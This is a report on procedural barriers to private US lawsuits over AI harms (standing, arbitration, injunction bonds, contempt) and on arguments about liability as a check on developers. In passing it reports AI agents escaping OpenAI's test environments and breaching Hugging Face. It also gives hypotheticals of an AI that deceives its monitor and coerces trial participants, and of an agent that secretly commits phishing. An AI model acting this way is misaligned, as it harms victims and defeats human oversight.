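# Procedural barriers to private lawsuits over AI harms in the United States

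## What a private lawsuit must get through

A private lawsuit is a civil case in which a person, business or organisation, rather than a government, asks a court for money or for an order against someone it accuses of wrongdoing. People in the United States have begun to bring such suits against AI developers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes five filed within two days in October 2026. Four came from individuals or families who say that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, harmed them, and the fifth concerned children's data.

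Whether such suits can make developers pay for harm, or behave more carefully, depends on more than who is in the right. Four sets of rules can stop a suit before a court decides whether the company did anything wrong, or weaken what the court does afterwards:

- standing, the requirement that a plaintiff (the party who sues) has a personal stake, usually an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy;
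- arbitration clauses, contract terms that send disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court;
- injunction bonds, the money or guarantee that a plaintiff posts to cover the defendant's losses if an early court order proves wrong;
- limits on contempt, the court's power to fine or otherwise pressure a party until it obeys.

This report calls all four barriers procedural because none of them depends on whether the company behaved badly. Lawyers would not classify them all that way, since standing is a limit on the power of courts and an arbitration clause is part of a contract. The report does not cover defences on the merits, such as the arguments that a chatbot's output is protected speech, that Section 230 (the federal statute that shields online services from liability for what others post) covers it, or that the product did not cause the injury. The law described is US federal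 and state law as of December 2026.

### From complaint to enforcement

A suit begins with a complaint. According to the federal judiciary's guide *Civil Cases*, the plaintiff uses it to describe the injury, explain how the defendant caused it, show that the court has authority over the case and ask for a remedy. In federal court the defendant then generally has 21 days to answer.

A company with good lawyers will often try to end the case before answering the complaint, by filing a motion to dismiss. U.S. Courts lists the usual grounds: the court has no authority over the case or the defendant, the plaintiff delivered the papers improperly, the law recognises no such claim, or the plaintiff lacks standing. So standing is normally the first of the four barriers a plaintiff meets. In federal court, a defendant can raise it again at any later point.

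At about the same time, the company asks the judge to compel arbitration under the arbitration clause. If the judge agrees, the dispute leaves court, usually before the plaintiff has seen any of the company's internal documents.

A plaintiff who cannot wait for the end of a case can ask, within days of filing, for a preliminary injunction, which restrains the defendant while the case is pending. If the judge agrees, the plaintiff may still have to post security, called an injunction bond, before the order takes effect.

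If the case survives, discovery follows. Each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions, including in depositions, where witnesses testify under oath before trial. If one person sues on behalf of many, the judge must also decide whether to certify a class, commonly after some discovery. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that no factual dispute requires one. Any remaining claims go to trial before a jury or a judge, and the plaintiff must show that they are more likely true than not.

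Very few cases reach trial. In the year to September 2025 the federal district courts closed 355,243 civil cases, of which 1,462, or 0.4%, ended at trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-5*. Northern Florida alone closed 148,428 of them, which CPR's *MDL Cases Soar* attributes to a mass litigation over defective earplugs, the largest such docket in history. Outside that district, about 0.7% of cases ended at trial and about 87% ended before the pretrial stage, either with no action by the court or after an early ruling. The figures do not include how many of these early endings were settlements that satisfied the plaintiff, so they do not measure how often plaintiffs fail. They show that most cases end early, at the stage when standing and arbitration can block a suit.

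Lawsuits also take years to reach trial. The U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile* gives a median of 33.7 months from filing to trial for the year to June 2026. In the Northern District of California, which covers San Francisco, the median was 36.9 months in the year to September 2025. An AI developer may release several generations of models in that time.

After a verdict, the loser can appeal. A defendant who owes money will usually want to delay payment during the appeal, which normally requires an appeal bond as security for the judgment. The bond is the only device described here that burdens the company instead of the plaintiff. The last step is enforcement, where a plaintiff who has won money can go after the defendant's assets, but one who has won a court order depends on the court's willingness to use contempt.

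### Suing as a group

Many injuries are too small, or too expensive to prove, for one person to take to court. If a developer misuses someone's data and the loss is worth $500, few lawyers would take that case on its own. AI makes the problem worse, because showing a model was defective may require expert testing that costs more than even a serious claim is worth.

The usual answer is a class action, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The judgment generally binds the whole class, including people who took no part. A judge must first approve the class under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Certification Requirements* sets out the rule's four conditions. The class must be too large for everyone to join individually, its members must share some question of law or fact, the named plaintiffs'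 claims must be typical of the rest, and those plaintiffs must represent the others fairly. The suit must also fit one of the rule's categories. The two that matter most here are a class that seeks an injunction and a class that seeks damages, whose members may opt out.

Claims about chatbot conversations fit these conditions less well than claims about data collection. A developer that collects every child's data in the same way has treated all the children alike, so a data claim suits a class. The proposed class action of October 2026 was of this kind. But each user has a different conversation with a chatbot, so a claim that the conversation drove someone to psychosis depends on that person's messages, health and losses.

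Lawyers for those users are instead pursuing their cases in a single California proceeding, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that filed many of the cases, expects the proceeding to handle shared questions more efficiently. Each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. Coordination spreads the cost of experts and discovery, but it does little for someone who lost $500. That person needs a class action, which can be blocked by a class-action waiver, a term by which customers give up the right to sue as a group.

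### How a suit can discipline a company

The most familiar remedy is damages, which the defendant pays to the plaintiff. Compensatory damages cover the plaintiff's losses, from hospital bills to pain and suffering. Punitive damages are added to punish the defendant and warn others. In theory, a developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes will spend money to avoid causing it. But damages come after the injury, and they are limited by what the defendant can pay. Four nonprofits raised the second limit when they sued five AI companies in November 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a warning in Anthropic's filing for its share sale that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

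An injunction is an order to do something or to stop doing it, and a court can issue one before any harm occurs. Federal courts grant three kinds. A temporary restraining order lasts up to 14 days, a preliminary injunction usually lasts until the court has heard the case, and a permanent injunction follows a win by the plaintiff at trial.

*Explaining preliminary injunction* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the test for getting a preliminary injunction in federal court, which comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The plaintiff must be likely to win and likely, not just possibly, to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot cure. The balance of hardships and the public interest must also favour the order. The federal appeals court that covers California is somewhat more lenient and will accept "serious questions" on the merits if the hardships tip sharply towards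 the plaintiff. State courts have their own tests. In March 2026, a federal court issued such an order against an AI product, barring Perplexity, an AI search company, from running its browser's AI agents inside password-protected Amazon accounts. The plaintiff was one of the largest companies in the world and had a commercial interest to protect, so its position was very different from that of a grieving family or a charity.

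Discovery can also force a company to hand over internal documents, which may matter to a plaintiff well before any verdict. The family of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI refused to release the full chat history, according to Canadian Lawyer's *ChatGPT encouraged matricide, claims San Francisco suit against OpenAI, Microsoft*. A court can order a company to produce such records, but the public may not see them. Material exchanged in discovery is not part of the trial record, and settlements often keep both the evidence and the amount paid private. Disclosure disciplines companies mainly when documents appear in a filing or at trial.

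When an appeals court rules that, for example, a chatbot is a product under product liability law, the courts below it must follow that ruling, and every developer's lawyers will adjust their advice. A trial judge's ruling may persuade other judges but does not bind them, a jury verdict decides only one case, and a settlement or an arbitrator's award sets no precedent. A company that faces many similar claims therefore has a good reason to settle the strongest ones.

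### Who enforces the law, and in which court

On 14 October 2026, the day of the four individual suits, the attorneys general of eight states also sued OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel.

Public enforcement avoids some of these barriers. A state acts under powers its legislature has given its officials, so it usually doesn't need to show the kind of injury a private plaintiff must. An attorney general has not accepted ChatGPT's terms of use. In federal court, the United States and its agencies do not have to post a bond to get an injunction, but states are not exempt. But officials choose their cases with limited staff and political considerations in mind, and a person whose case they don't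 take gets nothing from public enforcement.

Legislators can include in a statute a private right of action, a provision that lets private persons as well as officials enforce it. Where a statute lacks one, an injured person can still sue under general law that courts have developed, such as negligence and product liability. The suits against OpenAI rely heavily on those two. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) also lets private plaintiffs sue to stop unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

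Most private lawsuits over AI harms rest on state law, and most stay in state courts. Pew Charitable Trusts' *What Do State Courts Work On?* (2024) reports that those courts receive about 13 million "community and business matters" a year, most commonly debt and landlord-tenant disputes. The federal district courts received 359,059 new civil cases in the year to June 2026. Federal courts hear civil cases only on certain grounds, mainly that the case raises a question of federal or constitutional law, involves the federal government, or is a dispute between residents of different states over more than $75,000. Contract and injury cases mostly go to state courts, which, according to U.S. Courts' *Comparing Federal & State Courts*, also have the final say on what state law means.

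The choice of court affects which barriers a plaintiff faces. The federal Constitution limits who may sue in federal court, but states may set looser rules for their own courts.

One event can lead to lawsuits in both state and federal court. The estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco, while the estate of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, sued in federal court there. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to halt the son's case in favour of the mother's. The Daily Journal (2026) reported that Seeborg refused in April 2026 because of "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one. The two courts may therefore apply the same California law to the same conversations and reach different results.

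### Three plaintiffs

The barriers do not fall equally on everyone, and three plaintiffs make the differences easier to see.

One is a paying chatbot user who accepted the company's terms without reading them, suffered serious harm after months of conversation, and wants compensation. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued OpenAI in October 2026, are in a similar position. They say ChatGPT manipulated them over several months until they suffered psychosis, from which they are now recovering.

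Another plaintiff is a bystander harmed by someone else's use of an AI system, who never opened an account or agreed to anything. Adams is one example, described in the lawsuit as "an innocent third party who never used ChatGPT" (quoted in Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). A living example is a woman who sued OpenAI in April 2026 over an ex-boyfriend who, she says, used the chatbot to write false clinical-style reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026). Bystanders, too, want compensation and, if the danger continues, an order to make the company stop it.

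The last is an advocacy group that wants to prevent a harm that has not happened yet. It has no hospital bills to show and asks for no damages. It wants a court to stop a developer from building or releasing a system that the group considers too dangerous. The nonprofits behind the November 2026 suit nearly fit this description. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI are asking a San Francisco judge, under the UCL, to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. But they also point to a past event, in July 2026, when AI agents escaped OpenAI's test environments and broke into another company's platform. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits also say they have had to divert resources from other planned work to deal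 with the threat.

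## The case for lawsuits as a check on AI developers

People who want more private lawsuits against AI developers argue that the developer collects the revenue from a new system while strangers bear part of the risk. If those strangers could sue and win, the developer would have a reason to be careful. Every rule that blocks a valid claim weakens that reason, so supporters want legislators and courts to lower the barriers.

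This view has an unusual mix of supporters. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has brought several suits against AI companies, argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general" while Congress is deadlocked. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill in July that would let victims of an AI catastrophe sue, including in class actions, and would ban forced arbitration of their claims. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best assured if "creators are liable for what they build and generate".

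Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, prefer existing liability law to new rules, but this position is weaker than it sounds because it is compatible with leaving every arbitration clause in place. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, wants AI companies to pay for the damage they cause but objects to using liability as an argument against regulation.

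### Liability as a price on risk

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has made the fullest case for using lawsuits as a check on AI developers. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) treats the danger from advanced AI as a negative externality, a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders. The textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the cost pay it. A tax does this well for carbon dioxide, because a ton does about the same damage whoever emits it and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Harm from AI is hard to price in advance, but once someone has been injured, the injury will often be traceable to one system and one developer.

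*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) adds that bystanders need liability most. Unhappy users can switch to a competitor, which gives the company some reason to improve, but a bystander whose identity an AI agent has stolen can't apply that pressure. Weil also argues that liability works when experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, because a regulator has to settle that question before writing a rule, while a court only has to look at what happened.

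In an ordinary injury case, the plaintiff must show that the company was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. Weil thinks courts apply this rule too narrowly. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have done. He similarly expects courts to ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built the system at all. Since nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, a company could follow every established practice and still cause a disaster without owing damages.

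Weil therefore wants strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. The law already applies this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, and Porcaro (2026) would extend it to advanced AI in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*. Weil also helped design a narrower Rhode Island bill. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly does so by phishing and identity theft. Under the bill, the developer would have to compensate the victims if they showed that a human who did the same thing would have committed a civil wrong, and that neither the user nor any firm that modified the model intended or could have foreseen the agent's conduct.

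Courts may not impose strict liability on AI makers without a statute. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to do so if they see the technology as socially useful, though he thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. In October, Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) was still calling for three changes to the law.

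### What the barriers do to the incentive

A company that weighs costs against benefits will pay for a precaution if the precaution costs less than the expected liability it avoids. Expected liability is the chance that the company has to pay, multiplied by the amount. The company takes enough care only if its expected liability matches the harm it expects to cause. If half of the injured people recover nothing, the company has only as much incentive to take care as one that does half the damage.

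Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flaw in a chatbot will injure 1,000 users at $100,000 each, for a total of $100 million, and the developer could fix it for $30 million. A fifth of the claims fail for lack of standing. Three quarters of the remaining users give up because of the arbitration clause and class-action waiver. Half of those who remain can prove their case.

| Stage | Share of claims that survive it | Harm the developer still expects to pay for |
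|---|---|---|
| Before any barrier | 100% | $100 million |
| Standing | 80% | $80 million |
| Arbitration clause and class-action waiver | 25% | $20 million |
| Proof of fault and causation | 50% | $10 million |

The developer expects to pay $10 million, a tenth of the harm, so it has no financial reason to spend $30 million on the fix. Without the two procedural barriers, half of the claims would succeed, expected liability would be $50 million, and the fix would save the developer money.

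Higher damages could restore the incentive. If the company pays for only one injury in ten, each award has to be ten times the harm, or $1 million for a $100,000 injury. In general, the multiplier is one divided by the probability of paying. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell based a theory of punitive damages on this rule in 1998.

But the same multiplier doesn't suit every victim. Suppose the flaw also injures bystanders, whom the arbitration clause doesn't bind. Then 40% of their claims succeed (80% of 50%), and the right multiplier for them is 2.5. Tenfold awards would make the developer pay four times the total harm it did to them. Removing the arbitration barrier avoids this problem, which is a good reason to lower barriers before raising damages.

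The table omits injunction bonds and contempt because they affect court orders, not damages. Suppose ten plaintiffs each deserve an early order to take the feature offline. Two lack standing, four cannot afford the bond, and the company disobeys one of the remaining four orders. That leaves three plaintiffs with orders the company obeys. A damages multiplier would not help any of the ten, because they did not ask for money.

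Real incentives are stronger than the table suggests, because defence costs and bad publicity hurt a company even when it wins. Making companies liable for the full harm may not always be the best rule, however. The economist Joshua Gans has modelled AI services that productive users, attackers and defenders all buy. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026), compensation weakens victims' own defences and raises attackers' profits, and liability can also price out productive users. Partial liability is best in some of his cases. These findings matter most for hacking, where victims can do a lot to protect themselves, and have little bearing on a family whose relative a chatbot has harmed.

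### Harm done at scale

In the example, most claims disappear at the arbitration stage, where people lose the ability to sue together. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, explains in "Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation" (2026) why that loss matters so much for AI. A $100,000 claim is worth bringing if the suit costs $30,000 but not if it costs $200,000, and expert proof about an algorithm can raise the cost that much unless a whole class shares the expense.

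AI can also make people's claims more alike. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million female employees who alleged discrimination in pay and promotion, largely because thousands of managers had made the decisions separately. If a single algorithm had made them, whether it was biased would have been a question common to the whole class. Wilf-Townsend sees the same pattern in lawsuits over rent-setting software, which replaced the separate judgments of many landlords. Chatbots tend to make claims less alike, because each user has a different conversation.

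Legislators can influence which of these effects is stronger. They can make the developer liable instead of the firm that deployed the system, since the developer's training choices are the same for everybody. They can also penalise the use of a forbidden tool without requiring proof of how it affected each person. A job applicant has sued the pharmacy chain CVS on roughly this basis, alleging that its AI-scored video interview amounted to an illegal lie detector test.

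Some harms can be detected only across a group. Wilf-Townsend imagines a broker's chatbot that recommends the firm's most profitable products to 5,000 customers, when an honest one would have recommended them to 4,000. Nobody can tell which 1,000 customers the chatbot misled, so each of the 5,000 has only a 20% chance of being a victim, which is too low to win an individual suit. A class action could pay all 5,000 a fifth of the damages, and the firm would pay for exactly the harm it did. Courts have been reluctant to award damages this way in mass injury cases. Wilf-Townsend has since expressed doubt that litigation moves fast enough for AI.

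### Enforcement without an agency

Existing law already allows many of these suits, so supporters don't have to wait for Congress to create a regulator. Lawsuits can also bring out facts that outsiders don't have. According to press reports that Porcaro cites, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its agents were behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed further breaches only after more reporting. A plaintiff with a pending lawsuit could have requested the logs and testimony from the engineers, and a judge could have enforced the request.

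A plaintiff needs specific facts to survive a motion to dismiss, but discovery normally comes later. This is the Future of Life Institute's main argument for strict liability: "Victims can't prove what they can't see." Even a plaintiff who obtains the developer's records may need experts and a lot of computing power to interpret them.

Private lawsuits are also harder for a president to stop than agency enforcement. In *The Litigation State* (2010), the political scientist Sean Farhang reported that private parties brought 97% of the 1.65 million lawsuits filed over a decade to enforce federal statutes. He argued that Congress deliberately encouraged these suits by letting winning plaintiffs recover their lawyers' fees and extra damages, partly because it did not trust presidents to enforce the law. A president can weaken an agency by appointing a passive head or asking for a smaller budget,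 but neither stops thousands of private lawyers, who are paid with their opponents' money when they win. In later work with Stephen Burbank and Herbert Kritzer, Farhang added that private suits draw on what victims know and keep the cost off the public budget.

Burbank and Farhang's *Rights and Retrenchment* (2017) found that opponents of private enforcement mostly failed to cut it back in Congress but did much better in the Supreme Court, often through rulings on technical matters such as class actions and arbitration that the public hardly noticed. If that is right, procedural rulings can block private enforcement fairly easily, even though it is difficult to defund.

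This research explains why the United States relies on private lawsuits and who has tried to limit them. It does not show that the lawsuits made companies behave better. It also concerns federal statutes, while most AI injury cases are brought under state law.

### Catastrophes and near misses

Damages can deter only a defendant that can pay them. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil points out that once the harm from a disaster exceeds what a company can pay, any further harm costs the company nothing. Take a developer with $50 billion that runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of harm (again, invented numbers). The expected harm is $10 billion. The developer can lose at most its $50 billion, so its expected liability is $500 million, or 5% of the expected harm, even if every victim sues and wins. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil says he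 believes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes of this kind. Insurers have some reason to worry too, because *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) presents evidence that AI incidents are becoming rarer per use while the worst losses from a single incident are growing.

Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, so that developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe while they still can and while courts can still enforce judgments. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug, struggles to recruit honestly, and tricks or pressures 100 people into taking part. It also deceives the system that monitors it. Each participant suffers $100,000 of harm, $10 million in all. The jury finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% risk of an uninsurable catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion in harm on average. That risk has an expected cost of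 $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

The developer pays the $2 billion only if the trial visibly goes wrong, so the award must account for the chance that it doesn't. If equally risky deployments visibly fail one time in ten, the award has to be ten times larger to have the same effect, by the same logic as the multiplier above. The total also depends on how many participants sue. If 75 of the 100 had signed an arbitration clause and never pursued their claims, and the other 25 received $20 million each, the developer would pay $500 million instead of $2 billion.

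Weil concedes that current law is an obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts distrust awards that are many times larger than compensatory damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court suggested that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. The ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. He also acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his law review article, that there is no precedent for punishing a defendant for harm that never occurred. He thinks state courts have the power to change the punitive damages rules, but he considers legislation more likely, and also better because a statute can warn companies in advance.

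Weil responds to doubts that a jury could estimate a 0.2% risk of catastrophe by arguing that a regulator has to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and before any system has failed. That seems right, but a regulator can act on a rough judgment that a system is too dangerous, while a jury would have to convert its estimate into a dollar figure. Lowering the estimate from 0.2% to 0.02% would cut the award by $1.8 billion.

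Weil's other remedy is compulsory insurance, with coverage that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer would need either a policy or enough capital of its own before deployment. This brings in a cautious outsider, the insurer, and makes the developer pay for risk immediately, even if its managers think the danger is imaginary. However, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes existential risks as commercially uninsurable and suggests that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge premiums that reflect the risk. Uncertainty about liability can also make coverage unaffordable or sometimes unavailable, as it did for vaccine makers, day-care providers and towns in the 1980s, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts. Weil would accept a lack of coverage when a developer cannot convince any insurer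 that its system is safe.

### Proof, and harms that have not happened

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the plaintiff must still prove that the AI system caused the injury. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that this is often possible without examining the model's inner workings. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. Proving causation is harder when several parties shaped the result. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents settle how to divide responsibility between a developer and the business or person using its agent. Weil himself gives an example where causation fails completely. If Meta releases a model openly, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI then rushes out a dangerous system to stay ahead, no court would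 make Meta pay for the resulting harm.

Liability may also discourage companies from looking for danger. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as a basis for AI suits but calls tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects, because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks. Under a negligence rule, a memo showing that a company knew about a problem is the plaintiff's best exhibit. Strict liability reduces this disincentive because the company pays whether or not it knew, and Weil argues that only strict liability rewards developers for seeking out new precautions. But punitive damages based on how risky the system looked would bring back part of the problem.

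The remaining assumption is that some harm has already occurred. Near-miss damages relax this assumption but still require an injured plaintiff. Weil accepts that the scheme fails if developers expect few warning shots, which are small failures that point to a larger danger. The Hugging Face breach was arguably a warning shot, because the agents took little more than the answers to a test of hacking ability but could have taken something much worse. Weil also accepts that companies might learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without reducing the large risk. He would therefore tie the punitive award to how closely the two risks move together, so that a company pays most when the precaution it skipped would have reduced both.

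## The case for the barriers, and the case for regulators instead

People who want to lower the barriers assume that many of the claims they block are good. Business groups and corporate defense lawyers think the barriers mostly stop suits that nobody should have filed. Other critics, most of them academics, do not particularly favor the barriers but think courts would be the wrong main tool for controlling AI even if all four disappeared.

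### The barriers as filters

The main argument for standing is that, without it, private lawyers would in effect decide how strictly the country enforces its laws, since anyone could sue over any breach. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court reasoned that this choice belongs to the executive branch, because private plaintiffs do not answer to voters. The Court gave the example of a woman who drives home near a reckless driver and arrives unhurt. That is normally "cause for celebration, not a lawsuit", and she can sue only if the driver hits her.

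The nonprofits' suit of November 2026 shows why this might matter for AI. They want one San Francisco judge to stop five companies from developing new models. The result would affect hospitals, schools, the armed forces and anyone with a pension, few of whom would be in the courtroom. Members of Congress can hear from all of them, compromise, and change the law the following year if it works badly, while a judge mostly has to rely on what the parties present. The nonprofits sued in state court, where the constitutional limits on federal courts don't apply, but the objection to a judge settling the question is much the same.

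Injunction bonds protect a defendant from a judge's mistake. A judge who grants a preliminary injunction decides on incomplete evidence and will sometimes be wrong. If the company later wins, the bond is generally its only way to recover what the order cost it, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *W. R. Grace v. Local Union 759* (1983). An order that wrongly stopped all of Anthropic's sales for a month would cost it about $5.6 billion in revenue, based on its revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). A bond also makes plaintiffs consider how strong their case is. Someone who risks nothing might ask for an order just to gain leverage in settlement talks.

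Limits on contempt have a similar defence. Courts can impose heavy fines for breaking an order, which seems unfair when the order was unclear and the company followed a reasonable reading of it.

Supporters of arbitration argue that it is cheaper and faster than court. McTigue and Slawe (2025) make this case in *Private Power, Public Harm*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform. The Chamber is the country's largest business lobby, and McTigue and Slawe are lawyers at Skadden, a firm that represents large companies. They point out that the number of federal civil cases pending for more than three years rose from 18,280 in March 2004 to 81,617 in March 2024. Arbitrators have no such backlog, and the parties can choose one who knows the subject and agree on simpler rules of evidence. Customers may also win more money. McTigue and Slawe report that between 2014 and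 2021 the median award to consumers at the two big arbitration providers, the American Arbitration Association and JAMS, was more than three times the median in court. The median award to employees was double the median in court.

Those medians cover only people who reached an award, so they leave out customers who never filed because their claim was too small to pursue alone. The claims that reach an arbitrator may also differ from the ones that reach a judge. And most of the Chamber's report is a complaint about mass arbitration, in which thousands of customers do file claims at once.

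*The Case for Keeping AI Disputes Out of Court* (2026), the law firm Goodwin's advice to AI companies, favors arbitration mainly for a different reason, secrecy. It carries a notice that it may count as advertising. In court, an opponent can demand training data, model designs and algorithms, and Goodwin's lawyers think judges have shown little sympathy when companies object. A court ordered OpenAI to hand over a disputed training dataset, though under seal. JAMS has written rules for AI disputes that set levels of confidentiality in advance and let qualified experts examine a system in a secure environment. Goodwin expects these cases to take months instead of years.

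Goodwin has commercial, licensing and employment contracts in mind, and two companies arguing over a licence may both prefer privacy. For an injured chatbot user, that privacy is a drawback. The user's lawyer may get to see the records, but the next victim's lawyer and the public won't. Goodwin and the supporters of lawsuits more or less agree about how arbitration affects disclosure, but they disagree about whether that effect is good.

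### Suits that pay lawyers

Goldberg and Hansen make the most direct argument against private lawsuits over AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, an October 2025 paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank with roots among centrist Democrats. Both work at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that defends companies in this kind of litigation, and Goldberg manages its Washington office. They object to statutes that let private lawyers collect fixed penalties for violations that hurt nobody, but not to injured people suing for compensation.

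Class actions can be lucrative when a statute sets a penalty for each violation. The federal statute on unwanted calls and texts allows up to $1,500 for each one. If a company texts a million customers once, a class action claiming the texts were improper could seek $1.5 billion. Even if the company complied with the law and its lawyers give it a 95% chance of winning, its expected loss is $75 million, and a careful board might pay that much to avoid the risk. The class's lawyers would take a share, and each customer would get very little. Judges have worried about these "in terrorem" settlements, which are driven more by the size of the possible loss than by the strength of the claim.

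Goldberg and Hansen's chief example of excessive litigation is Illinois's biometric privacy law. They also cite the calls statute, under which plaintiffs filed 2,788 cases in 2024, 67% more than the year before, and a woman who brought more than 600 disability suits in five years over the websites of hotels where she had no plans to stay. Another example is from California, where lawyers sued car dealers for writing "APR" instead of "annual percentage rate". In 2004 the state's voters restricted suits of that kind to people who had lost money or property. Goldberg and Hansen also warn that a class settlement can hurt someone with a serious injury, who may lose the right to sue in return for a small payment.

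Goldberg and Hansen expect the same to happen with AI, and think it would be worse there, because it is often unclear whether an error came from the developer, the business that deployed the model, or the user. A state attorney general can investigate before deciding whom to punish, while private lawyers "sue first and ask questions later". Goldberg and Hansen would give government lawyers the sole power to enforce any new AI statute and let companies fix violations before paying a penalty. As evidence that this approach works, they cite California's attorney general, who said in 2021 that 75% of the companies that received notices under the state's privacy law had come into compliance.

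Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A rise in suits over unwanted calls may just mean that companies made more unwanted calls. Companies that can always fix violations after officials notice them have little to lose by waiting, and California has since dropped the automatic right to fix them. Goldberg and Hansen also write that the Supreme Court held in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) that a suit over an inaccurate online profile should end for lack of standing, but the justices sent the case back to the appeals court, which let it continue.

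Goldberg and Hansen reported that every state AI bill with a private right of action had failed. That same month, California enacted a companion chatbot law that includes one. Only people who have suffered an injury in fact can bring a private suit under the law, which partly meets Goldberg and Hansen's objection.

If Goldberg and Hansen are right, lawmakers should be careful about fixed penalties for harmless violations, but that doesn't justify the other barriers. A barrier is useful if it stops more bad claims than good ones. An arbitration clause binds a badly injured customer just as it binds an uninjured one, and a bond requirement screens plaintiffs by how much money they have, which has little to do with the strength of their claims. Goldberg and Hansen say people harmed by AI can already sue under existing law, but a chatbot user who has accepted an arbitration clause may not be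 able to do that in court.

### The delay argument

Daniel Wilf-Townsend, the Georgetown professor who thinks algorithms can make class actions easier, is much more pessimistic about the speed of courts. His main example in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (2026) is the *New York Times* suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The newspaper sued in December 2023, alleging that the companies had infringed its copyright by training models on its articles. The main defence is fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission. By May 2026 the case had more than 1,300 docket entries (numbered filings and orders) and no trial in sight. Its judges had dealt with motions to dismiss, merged it with similar cases, and supervised disputes over training data and the records of millions of users' conversations.

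The AI industry grew during the litigation. To give some idea of the pace, Wilf-Townsend compares the docket with the revenue of Anthropic, which is not a party to the case. The last row adds figures for October, using the company's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

| Time | Latest docket entry | Anthropic's annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 1,082 | $9 billion |
| Spring 2026 | 1,266 | nearly $20 billion |
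| October 2026 | over 2,200 | about $67 billion |

Entry 1,082 was a request for Microsoft's chatbot logs, and entry 1,266 was a letter about the deposition of an expert.

Wilf-Townsend mainly argues that delay changes the outcome. The law on fair use is uncertain enough for a judge to write a plausible opinion either way. In 2023, a ruling against OpenAI would have disrupted a young industry. By 2026, the planned yearly capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft was about as large as the economy of Sweden or Argentina, and much of it depended on being able to train models in the usual way. Few judges want to put that at risk. Wilf-Townsend notes that the one copyright ruling that has cost an AI company a large sum, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, did not do so. Judge William Alsup found potential liability for using pirated books but did not rule against the training method, and Anthropic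 settled for $1.5 billion.

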